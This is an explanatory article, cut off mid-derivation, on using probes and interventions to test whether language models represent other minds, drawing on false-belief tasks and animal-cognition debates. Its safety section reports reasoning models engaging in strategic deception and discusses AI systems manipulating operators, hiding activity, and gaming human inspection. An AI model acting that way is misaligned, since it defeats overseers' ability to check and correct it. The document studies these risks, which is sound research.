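# Using interpretability tools to check whether parts of a neural network model other minds

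## What the check looks for and why people want it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants, knowledge and feelings to others, and to expect people to act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Psychologists have studied it in children and animals for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to look for something like it inside neural networks, especially language models. These are the systems behind chatbots, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The research is part of interpretability, which tries to understand a network by studying its internal computations as well as its output.

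A very short story illustrates what researchers are looking for: Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave several language models stories of this form and had them complete a sentence. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

The same network gives both answers from the same story, so something inside it must keep the two colours apart. It could be a model of another mind, which is an internal state that stands for what some other agent believes, wants, knows or feels, and that can differ from what is true. But the network could also produce "blue" in a much simpler way, by repeating whichever colour came after Anna's name. That would be a shortcut, a rule that gets the right answer without representing a mental state.

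The Anna story is a simplified false-belief task, a kind of test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for children in 1983. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test of 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has separated Sally's belief from their own knowledge. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of Sally's mind could pass by saying where the marble is. The Sally-Anne test also requires more than the Anna story does, because nobody says what Sally believes and the child has to work it out from what she saw.

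### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer changes it. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. A researcher who has the network on their own machines can record or overwrite any of them.

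Elhage and colleagues, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2021, described this process in terms that later work has taken over. Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer "reads" from the stream, meaning that it takes the vector as input to a calculation, and "writes" to it by adding the result. If h_i is the vector at token number i, each step has the form

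h_i ← h_i + (output of the component).

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones put there.

Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that a head at token i can use the vectors of that token and all earlier tokens, but not later ones. Other components, called MLPs, process one token at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

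In the cup story, the final token is "is". At the bottom of the network, its vector encodes only that word and its position. At the top, the vector has to favour "blue" as the next word. Somewhere in between, attention heads must have copied a colour from earlier in the text, and because both "blue" and "red" appear there, something must have determined which one to use.

Information flows only forwards through the text, so the network processes the whole story before it reaches the question, which complicates the search. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that it helps such a network to store possibly useful information alongside the words of the story and retrieve it once the question arrives. A trace of Anna's belief might therefore be at the word "blue", at the question, or partly at each.

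### Is it there, does the network use it, and where is it?

To test whether a model's activations contain information about Anna's belief, a researcher records them for many stories in which the believed colour varies, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that colour from them. If the probe does better than chance and better than suitable controls, the belief is decodable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used this method between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and they urge care about what to conclude from it. In the cup story, for example, the word "blue" appears in the text, so a probe will probably find "blue" in the activations even if nothing connects it with Anna and no later step uses it.

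To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it. In a simple case, Steele and colleagues run the model on a story in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and on another in which the colour is red. Then they copy one small part of the activations from the "red" run into the "blue" run and leave everything else alone. The answer changes from blue to red. This swap, called an interchange intervention, shows that the copied activations carry the colour that ends up in the answer, but not yet that they represent it as something Anna believes.

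The location of the information matters because monitoring a system for models of other minds requires knowing which layer and token to watch, and removing the ability requires knowing which components to change.

Behavioural tests alone cannot settle these questions. Prakash and colleagues note that most earlier studies of theory of mind in language models relied on such tests, but a network could score well on false-belief tasks either by modelling Sally's mind or by using a shortcut. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between knowing what a network can do and understanding how it does it. Behavioural tests are also limited as a safety check, because a system could hold a detailed model of the person it is talking to without ever showing it in an answer.

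### Why a model of people might be dangerous

One worry is deception. To plant a false belief on purpose, a deceiver has to represent that other people can hold false beliefs, a point that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Wimmer's work in the 1980s. Deception requires this ability, but having it does not make someone a deceiver. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, gave language models tasks in which they had to act on what others knew, not just describe it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, readily engaged in strategic deception. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, identifies invasion of privacy and collective misalignment among interacting AI systems as further risks.

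A more radical response is to build an AI that does not model minds at all, or does so only in a very limited way. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that had many entries on AI alignment, describes such a system in *Behaviorist genie*. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. It is "behaviorist" if its designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and compares the AI to a behaviourist from the days when scientists disapproved of talk about people's inner mental lives.

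The proposal has five aims. Two concern "mindcrime", the mistreatment of a mind that exists only inside a computation. If an AI simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation might itself be able to suffer, so the designers want to prevent this both when the AI models humans and in the rest of its internal processes. The other three aims are to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers, to stop it from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, which might be hostile, and to make self-improvement somewhat harder for it. The last aim is plausible if an AI that understands little about minds also understands little about its own. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, which, according to Arbital, would be enough for some achievements of great importance.

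The entry sketches two ways to build it. One is a cleanly designed AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a problem threatens to become one about minds and diverts it to the approved models. The other is an AI with a known algorithm and no ability to improve itself, which its designers have deliberately given little capacity for modelling people. The builders might need, among other things, "a reliable way to tell" each time the AI tries to model a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected. Human monitors could approve each new subject by hand, but this would hardly be practical if the AI opened a new one every second.

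Arbital concedes that the restriction is severe, since it rules out many obvious ways of getting an AI to understand what people want from it. A commenter below the entry doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness for safety, and argues that an AI that stays under control only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble one way or another. That is a fair objection to the genie as a complete plan, but it has less force against the narrower wish to know whether a system is modelling people.

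### The transit system and the independent audit

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a milder position in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They asked for more research on safe AI that works without models of humans, alongside the research that uses them. By a human model they mainly mean a stand-in for human judgement, such as a program that predicts whether people would approve of some outcome. Much of their argument depends on the fact that what people approve of after a limited look can differ from what they would want on reflection.

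Suppose engineers want a very capable AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are not quite sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data for an invented city, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends a good deal on whether the AI models humans. If it knows about trains and cities but little about the people who will judge its work, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it could pass inspection with a design that merely looks good, and the engineers should expect this when such a design is easier to produce than a good one.

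A design that looks good to the engineers is more likely to be good if the system that produced it knows about the subject than if it knows about the engineers. When the system models humans, the engineers' inspection is no longer an independent check, because the outputs already reflect information about them. The authors compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by working through past papers. As the student's mark rises, it becomes a weaker measure of how well they know the material.

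Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. Engineers who reject every design in which they find a fault, then adjust the system and try again, will also end up favouring designs whose faults they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider this selection pressure weaker, because it acts only between rounds of debugging, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval during every run.

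They also worry that an ordinary bug could reverse the system's objective, in which case it would be better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences. A good psychological model would help a faulty system hide its activity, find holes in security or manipulate its operators, because the system could use it to predict which mistakes people are likely to make. If an AI accurately encodes human values and cares about them, outsiders could pressure it by threatening the things people value. Their concerns also include mind crime and unexpected agents, since a system that predicts a creature with goals might end up running a subsystem that pursues goals of its own. The authors think human modelling raises this last risk only slightly, and they do not present their case as decisive.

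These arguments call for rather different checks. For the independent audit, any information about human approval is a concern, even if the system represents no particular person's beliefs. For mind crime, a check would have to show whether a simulation can suffer, and a probe that reads off the colour of Anna's cup has no bearing on that. Research on false belief is most relevant to the worry about manipulation, but it doesn't fully address it, because keeping track of "blue" for a character over a few sentences is much easier than predicting how a programmer will respond to a lie.

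Two years later, Garrabrant gave a reason more closely tied to interpretability in a conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant thought that overseers might one day be able to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system was thinking about people legitimately or in order to manipulate them. If he was right, overseers could check whether a system obeyed a ban on modelling people at all, but not a ban that covered only manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and he pointed out that an AI whose reasoning humans supervise is likely to learn about humans from the supervision.

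### Models that ought to be there

Many people, however, want AI systems that model human minds. A tutor has to know that a pupil thinks heavy stones fall faster than light ones before it can correct the mistake. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, considers how theory of mind might help a system work out what a user means, adapt its conversation, respond with empathy and support cooperation in groups, along with the risks in each case. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that an assistant should be able to predict what the user will think of its responses, and that a clear case for using this ability is when the assistant infers that the user is in a dangerous state of mind. It also warns that such predictions will be unreliable, partly because the system will often have little evidence about the particular person. Anyone checking for this purpose will therefore want to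 know whether the model of the user is accurate as well as whether it exists. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use.

Someone who hopes to find a model of the user can stop at the first convincing result, but the builder of a behaviorist genie has to certify that no such model exists anywhere in the network, on any input, which is harder.

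The cup story shows how a search can miss what it is looking for. Steele and colleagues found a small part of the activations, which they call the value slot, that holds the attributed colour. When they altered it, the model's answers about reality changed as strongly as its answers about Anna's belief. A researcher who examined only the slot would have reported that the model does not separate belief from reality. The model does separate them, but at the question, where another part, the router, selects which colour the model gives. Searching for an unwanted model of a mind could be harder still. Arbital's *Mindcrime* predicts that if designers forbid an advanced AI the obvious ways of modelling humans, the next best way is likely to be some odd loophole that they had not imagined. They would be unlikely to have built a test for it.

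## What counts as a model of another mind, and how to build test cases

Steele and colleagues also wrote stories in which nobody says what the believer thinks. In one, Anna paints the cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The language model must complete "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is "blue", although the cup is now red.

Suppose a researcher finds a vector inside the network that correlates with the answer "blue". It counts as a model of Carol's mind if it meets four conditions. First, it has to stand for blue while the cup is red and, more generally, differ from reality whenever Carol's belief does. Second, it has to depend on what Carol could perceive, so that it would stand for red if she had watched Ben instead. Third, it has to be tied to Carol. If Dave watched only Ben, the network has to represent "red" for Dave and "blue" for Carol at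 the same time without mixing them up. Fourth, the network has to use it to predict what Carol will say or do, such as answering "blue" when asked the cup's color or passing over the cup when she wants a red one.

### Standards for a network's own beliefs

The most detailed standards of this kind are for judging whether a language model has beliefs of its own, rather than whether it models other minds. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for an internal marker that separates sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means the marker is mostly right about things the model ought to know. Coherence means the marker is logically consistent and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark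 the negation as false. Uniformity means the same way of reading the marker works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Use means the model relies on the marker when it produces text.

Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are each too weak a requirement alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy and reported high scores, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence doesn't single out belief either, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe could be almost as coherent as one that tracks truth. On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that marks truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities.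 They tested for use by altering activations so that true statements registered as false, then checking whether the model got worse at labeling statements true or false.

These requirements need changes before they apply to Carol. Accuracy has to mean matching what Carol believes, since a probe that tracks the truth about the cup will be wrong about her belief exactly when she is mistaken. Rewording the story should still leave the state unchanged, but people hold inconsistent beliefs, and a good model of such a person would have to include the inconsistency. Uniformity should hold across people as well as subjects. Use becomes easier to test because a story can state what Carol wants, which helps us predict what her belief should lead her to do. It is harder to know what output a model's own belief should lead to because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a truthful model and a deceptive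 one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

They also compare their list with one by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who requires that a representation can be wrong. They consider this requirement redundant for a model's own beliefs, but it is worth keeping for other minds, because the network can be wrong about Carol whether or not Carol is wrong about the cup. If the network misreads the story, stores "red" for Carol and predicts that she will say "red", it has misjudged her belief but may still have represented one. A researcher who looks only at correct answers will miss such cases.

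Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the vector, and the content is whatever the vector stands for. A researcher might know the vehicle exactly, down to the layer and the token, and still be unsure of the content. Because both colours in the story are blue, the vector could stand for the colour Carol believes the cup to be or for the colour used by the painter she was looking at.

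### The logical problem

Researchers who study animal minds have argued over this ambiguity for more than twenty years. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes one of the central experiments, by Brian Hare and colleagues. A low-ranking chimpanzee watches someone hide food, and later goes for that food more readily if a dominant rival did not see it being hidden. Largely because of such results, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, though probably no grasp of false belief. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already offered a simpler explanation, that the chimpanzee could be following a rule about behaviour. Under this rule, a rival who was present and facing the food will probably go after it, and one who was absent probably won't.

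The philosopher Robert Lurz put the objection in general form, and it became known as the logical problem. Animals cannot observe minds, so if they attribute mental states, they must rely on observable cues. Every mind-reading explanation therefore has a complementary one in which the animal makes the same prediction directly from those cues, without attributing a mental state. Roche, in *Povinelli’s Problem and Introspection*, gives the example of a child who predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may notice that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its line of gaze, conclude that it sees the bone, and expect dogs to chase bones they see. Or she may notice the same cues and, without concluding anything about what the dog sees, expect dogs with open eyes and a clear line of gaze to a bone to chase it. Varying the eyes and the line of gaze cannot separate these explanations,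 because they always make the same prediction. According to a review in American Scientist, Lurz examined the main experiments on animal mind-reading and found that none solved the problem.

Some researchers think better experiments could show whether an animal attributes mental states to others or only follows rules about their behaviour. One approach is to give an animal private experience of a new kind of barrier and then test whether it expects others to see through it. Because the animal has never watched others deal with such a barrier, it can't have learned a rule about how they behave around one. Dogs failed a test of this kind, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* indicates. Lurz and Carla Krachun proposed a contest over grapes between a chimpanzee and a human who always reaches for the larger one. The grapes' apparent sizes would be misleading,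 so a chimpanzee that understands how things look to others should be able to predict the human's mistakes. Roche objects that the chimpanzee could use the grapes' appearance as another cue, expecting the human to reach for whichever grape looks larger to the chimpanzee itself, without attributing anything to the human.

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues instead that the sceptics count too much as evidence. She adopts the severe testing view, on which a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test had it been false. Experiments with chimpanzees test the mind-reading hypothesis in this way but not the behaviour-reading hypothesis, so the results give little support to behaviour-reading even though they fit it. A sceptic who wants to weaken the evidence for mind-reading has to identify an actual confound.

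The lecture slides *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* agree with Halina that the problem is a sceptical one that no experiment could remove, but reject her positive conclusion because an animal might track mental states in many different circumstances without representing them. They also quote the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who thinks the real problem is that nobody has specified precisely enough what mind-reading is. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, was still asking how likely humans are ever to find out whether other animals engage in higher-order thinking.

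### Minimal theory of mind

Much of this debate assumes that an animal must either represent beliefs or represent only behaviour. Zawidzki (2013) calls this a false alternative in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013), the paper he comments on, asks what someone could represent, other than beliefs as such, that would let them track other people's beliefs within limits.

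The lecture slides *Minimal Theory of Mind* start from simple relations between an agent and the objects around it. They define an agent's field as the set of objects related to the agent by proximity, orientation and similar factors. Roughly, an agent encounters an object when the object is in the agent's field. An agent registers an object at a location if that is where the agent most recently encountered it. A few principles connect these relations with action. Agents can act purposefully on an object only if they have encountered it, they succeed only if they register it where it really is, and they look for it where they register it.

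These principles are enough to pass the Sally-Anne test. Sally last encountered her marble in the basket, so she registers it there and will look there, whatever Anne has done since. An observer who reasons this way passes without any notion that Sally takes something to be true. The same reasoning, extended from places to colours, gives the right answer for Carol, who last encountered the cup when it was blue.

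A registration can meet all four conditions for a model of another mind: it can differ from reality, it depends on perception, it belongs to a particular person and it predicts action. It still falls short of a concept of belief, because it links a person to an object and a place but leaves out how the person thinks of the object. Suppose Sally doesn't realise that the marble in the basket is the one she lost yesterday. Someone who understands belief can take this into account when predicting what she will do, but a registration can't represent it. The basic definition also leaves out anything Sally learns from another person's report. A network that keeps only registrations should therefore fail on stories where the right prediction depends on either kind of information, and researchers can write such stories to test for this.

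John Michael and Wayne Christensen objected that the account does not explain how flexible infants' mind-reading is. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, replied that it is compatible with infants later developing more sophisticated abilities that draw on general knowledge. The account is useful for work on neural networks even if it is wrong about infants, because it describes something definite that a network could have instead of a concept of belief.

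### What a view of the inside adds

The two explanations of the chimpanzee's behaviour differ in their internal steps. *Snipping or Editing?* discusses a version by the philosopher Elliott Sober in which the behaviour-reading chimpanzee goes straight from beliefs about the rival's behaviour to its own action. The mind-reading chimpanzee has an extra step in between, a belief about the rival's mind. Researchers have to infer from a chimpanzee's actions whether this step exists, but they can look for it inside a neural network.

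Andrew Whiten suggested treating a mental state as an intervening variable, a single state that collects many cues and feeds many predictions. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes this proposal as the closest thing to a criterion acceptable to both sides. Suppose a story can show in five ways that Carol knows the cup's colour, and her knowledge helps predict four things she might do. Separate rules linking each cue to each prediction would need 5 × 4 = 20 connections, while a single state in the middle needs 5 + 4 = 9. If a network has such a state, changing it should change all four predictions together. If the network has twenty separate rules, changing one should leave the others unchanged.

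This goes further than anything one can do with chimpanzees, but it does not settle what the intermediate state represents. If all five cues concern where Carol is looking, the state might only represent her line of sight, so the cues have to be of different kinds. If the state also changes when Ben tells Carol about the new coat of paint, or when she finds red paint on her sleeve, it cannot be just a record of her gaze. A sceptic could still say that it responds to a long list of observable cues, but the network would have to implement that list somehow, and researchers can check whether the items on it have separate machinery.

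Researchers still need well-chosen stories when they can inspect a network's internals. If "blue" is both Carol's belief and the last colour mentioned in every story, a probe trained on those stories could be detecting either one. Williams and colleagues make the related point that the search for mechanisms needs careful behavioural studies, with edge cases and patterns of failure that are characteristic of particular algorithms. They cite psychologist Tomer Ullman's work as one example.

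### Small changes to familiar stories

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best language models solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories and tested the most successful model, GPT-3.5, on them. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as what she believes it contains.

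Ullman then made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when he added that Sam cannot read, and 97% when a friend had told her to ignore the label and she believed the friend. It was 87% even when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

The other story is a version of the Sally-Anne test in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. It made the same prediction, with probabilities between 94% and 97%, in variants where the containers were transparent, where the cat sat on them instead of inside, and where Mark had phoned John to say he was going to move the cat. Ullman also asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, even though Mark had moved the cat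 himself. The physical details of the scene do not easily explain this error, which is consistent with a model that has learned from many similar stories to name the place where the object is not.

The results also depended on wording that should not matter. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%) more often than "chocolate" (36%), which contradicts its answer about what Sam believes. An earlier version of the paper reported "chocolate" here too, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space.

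Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, so nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying. That is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 had a general ability, but a failure can have other causes. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps to test different explanations. They found that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Such a model might represent Sam's belief adequately and lack only a piece of common sense about containers. Failing tests like these is therefore not enough to certify that a system does not model minds.

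GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that its successor GPT-4 matched humans on standard false-belief tasks and surpassed them on tests of irony, though its training data probably included the tasks. GPT-4 sometimes failed altered versions of a harder Sally-Anne test, which asks what one character thinks another one thinks. Ullman expected that later models might pass his variations, and worried that a systematic generator of such stories would give developers training material. He thought one could still doubt that models that passed had a theory of mind, because people judge minds by the process behind the behaviour as well as by the behaviour.

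### Forty-one models and 192 passages

Eight altered stories and one model are a narrow basis for general conclusions. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models from five families, all of which researchers can download and run themselves. They used twelve scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each scenario has sixteen versions, which come from four independent choices with two options each, for 12 × 16 = 192 passages in total:

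- The first character is present for the move, or absent.
- The final sentence asks directly what the character thinks, or indirectly where the character looks.
- The passage mentions the old or the new location first.
- The passage mentions the old or the new location most recently.

Two versions that differ in only one of these choices form a minimal pair. If the answer changes between them, the difference in the text must be responsible. The most important pair varies whether the first character is present, because the character's absence turns a true belief into a false one. A model that always names the old location would score 100% on the false-belief versions alone, but it gets half the passages wrong when the true-belief versions are included.

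For each passage, Trott and colleagues calculated the log odds of the two locations,

log P(old location) − log P(new location),

which are positive when the model favours the old location. They counted a model as sensitive to the character's knowledge if these log odds depended reliably on whether the character was present. Fourteen of the 41 models met this standard, all with an effect in the right direction. The standard is fairly weak. A model that gives the old location 90% when the character is absent and 70% when the character is present responds to the difference, but gets every true-belief passage wrong. Average accuracy over all the models was 56.4%, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. The 613 human participants, who read one passage each, were right about 82.7% of the time.

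Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The study left out the strongest commercial systems, so its scores do not show what those can do. Still, it found that many of the models whose internals researchers can inspect have little of the behaviour they might want to explain. A search for the mechanism has to begin with a model that reliably solves the task.

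The study also found that both the models and the human participants were more likely to choose the old location after "thinks" than after "looks for". The size of this bias in humans was close to the middle of the range for the models, whereas what the character knows affected humans more than any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because people often write that someone thinks something when it is uncertain or false. The word "thinks" alone can therefore push a model towards the right answer in a false-belief story, which is another reason to include true-belief stories and vary the verb.

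### Scoring the shortcuts

Steele and colleagues designed their stories against two shortcuts in particular, repeating the most recent colour and copying the only colour in the text. The story about Carol always contains two colours, and the order in which Anna and Ben paint varies independently of whom Carol sees. If Anna always uses blue and Ben red, this gives four versions:

| Order of painting | Carol sees | Right answer | Actual colour | Carol's belief |
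|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, then Ben | Anna | Blue | Red | False |
| Anna, then Ben | Ben | Red | Red | True |
| Ben, then Anna | Anna | Blue | Blue | True |
| Ben, then Anna | Ben | Red | Blue | False |

We can easily work out how different rules would score on these versions. The order gap is the score when Carol saw the last painter minus the score when she saw the first.

| Rule | Score | Order gap |
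|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the colour Carol saw | 100% | 0 |
| Repeat the last colour mentioned | 50% | 100 points |
| Repeat the first colour mentioned | 50% | −100 points |
| Give the actual colour of the cup | 50% | 100 points |
| Always give Anna's colour | 50% | 0 |
| Pick one of the two colours at random | 50% on average | 0 on average |
| Repeat the colour of the painter named last | 0% | 0 |
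| Repeat the colour of the painter named after "sees" | 100% | 0 |

The order gap can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the overall score. The three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 87% overall, but its order gap was 28 points. If both orders were equally common, it was nearly perfect in one and right about 73% of the time in the other. The three models with seven billion parameters that Steele and colleagues tested solved the task in both orders.

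Neither the score nor the gap can distinguish a model that repeats the last colour mentioned from one that reports the actual colour, because the last coat of paint determines the actual colour. The story that states both Anna's false belief and the reality can distinguish them, because its two clauses can appear in either order.

Steele and colleagues tested how much copying alone can achieve by giving a three-billion-parameter model stories about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour but only 28% when it mentioned two, which is worse than guessing between them, because it tended to give the real colour. Worked examples, which some models need to do the task at all, can also teach a model which clause to copy from. In the stories that contrast belief with reality, the examples use different verbs and sentence patterns from the test questions,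 so a model cannot succeed that way.

One rule in the table still gets every answer right without keeping track of what Carol saw. A network could look for the word "sees", take the name that follows it and repeat the colour next to that name earlier in the text. This would give the right answer in all four versions, in either order and with any colours. The network would appear to satisfy at least the first two of the four conditions for a model of another mind, because its answer differs from reality when Carol is wrong and changes when she watches someone else.

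Ruling it out requires stories in which Carol learns the colour, or fails to, in other ways. Ben might tell her afterwards what he did, so the right answer is "red" but the rule gives "blue". Carol might see Anna while a screen hides the cup, so she has no reason to believe either colour. The wording might also change to "Anna paints while Carol watches", so that the word "sees" never appears. If half the stories keep the original wording, and in the other half Carol sees only Anna but Ben then tells her the truth, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%.

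One can always repair the rule by adding an exception for what Ben says and another for the screen, which is the logical problem again. But each exception makes it less likely that a network learned exactly that rule, and makes it easier to test whether it did. Probes and interventions can help decide whether the network uses the rule with its exceptions or a model of Carol's belief, as long as the stories include cases where the two give different answers.

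## Decoding a character's beliefs from activations

The most common way to look for a character's belief inside a network is to train a probe on the network's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with the language models Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and later researchers reused much of their method.

Their stories came from BigToM, a collection that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues generated from templates with the help of GPT-4. In one story a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and the story ends by saying either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the pitcher and gave the model the story and the statement, without asking it anything. With two endings and two statements, each story yields four inputs, and each input gets two labels:

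| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The next step is to run the model on every input and record activations at the final token, by which point the model has processed both the story and the statement. Zhu and colleagues recorded the output of each attention head separately. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 heads, and the output of one head at one token is a vector x of 128 numbers. For each head they fitted a logistic regression,

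p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the estimated probability that the label is "yes", w is a list of 128 weights and b is a single number. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average penalty over the N training inputs,

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 when the label is "yes" and 2.3 when it is "no". The last step is to apply the finished probe to inputs that played no part in the fitting, and count how often it gives the more probable answer correctly.

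A linear probe like this one divides the 128-dimensional space with a flat boundary, and it succeeds only if most "yes" activations lie on one side and most "no" activations on the other. Researchers like linear probes because they are too simple to do much computation of their own, and because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, stress that this correspondence is still a hypothesis, and that the evidence that some features are linear is much stronger than the evidence that all are. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

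### Belief is harder to decode than reality

Zhu and colleagues fitted one set of probes to reality, another to the character's belief, and a third to both labels at once, which means choosing among four combinations. These are the results for the best head in Mistral-7B, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data:

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best head | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
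|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Whether the character believes it | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Many attention heads carried information about reality, in all but the first few layers. Activations from most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, and the ten heads that predicted it best were all in layer 10. DeepSeek-7B showed the same bias towards reality.

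The two right-hand columns matter more than the averages because a head that encoded only the actual state of the milk would fail on every false-belief story. The best head did almost as well on false beliefs as on true ones, so it must encode more than the state of the milk.

The joint score of 79% is more than three times the score from guessing, but a probe could achieve it without the network having worked out what Noor believes. A head might carry two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether the story ends with Noor seeing the swap. If we plot one on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical, the four rows of the first table become the corners of a square. Each corner corresponds to one combination of labels, and a linear probe with four classes can easily tell the corners apart, so it would score well even if the network had never put the two facts together.

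A straight line cannot separate "yes" from "no" when predicting the character's belief alone, because the "yes" cases, in which Noor believes the statement, are at opposite corners of the square. The best a line can do is cut off one corner, which gives 75% overall, with 100% in one kind of story and 50% in the other. The best head in layer 10 scored 81% and 76%, and varied little from one division of the data to the next, so it was not just cutting off a corner. Some earlier part of the network had probably combined the two facts already, so the 78.3% is better evidence of a represented belief than the 79.0%.

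The same geometry affects non-linear probes. Zhu and colleagues also tried a probe with one hidden layer of 256 units, and its accuracy was higher overall. They conclude that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form than a linear probe can read. That may be true, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine "the statement is true" with "Noor sees the swap" by itself. Its higher accuracy could therefore mean either that the model stored the belief in a complex form or that the probe computed it.

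### How well luck can score

A head's output has 128 numbers, so a linear probe has 129 quantities to adjust, the 128 weights and b. Suppose a researcher records 129 activations and labels them by tossing a coin. To separate them perfectly, it is enough to solve

w·x + b = 1 for each "yes" and w·x + b = −1 for each "no".

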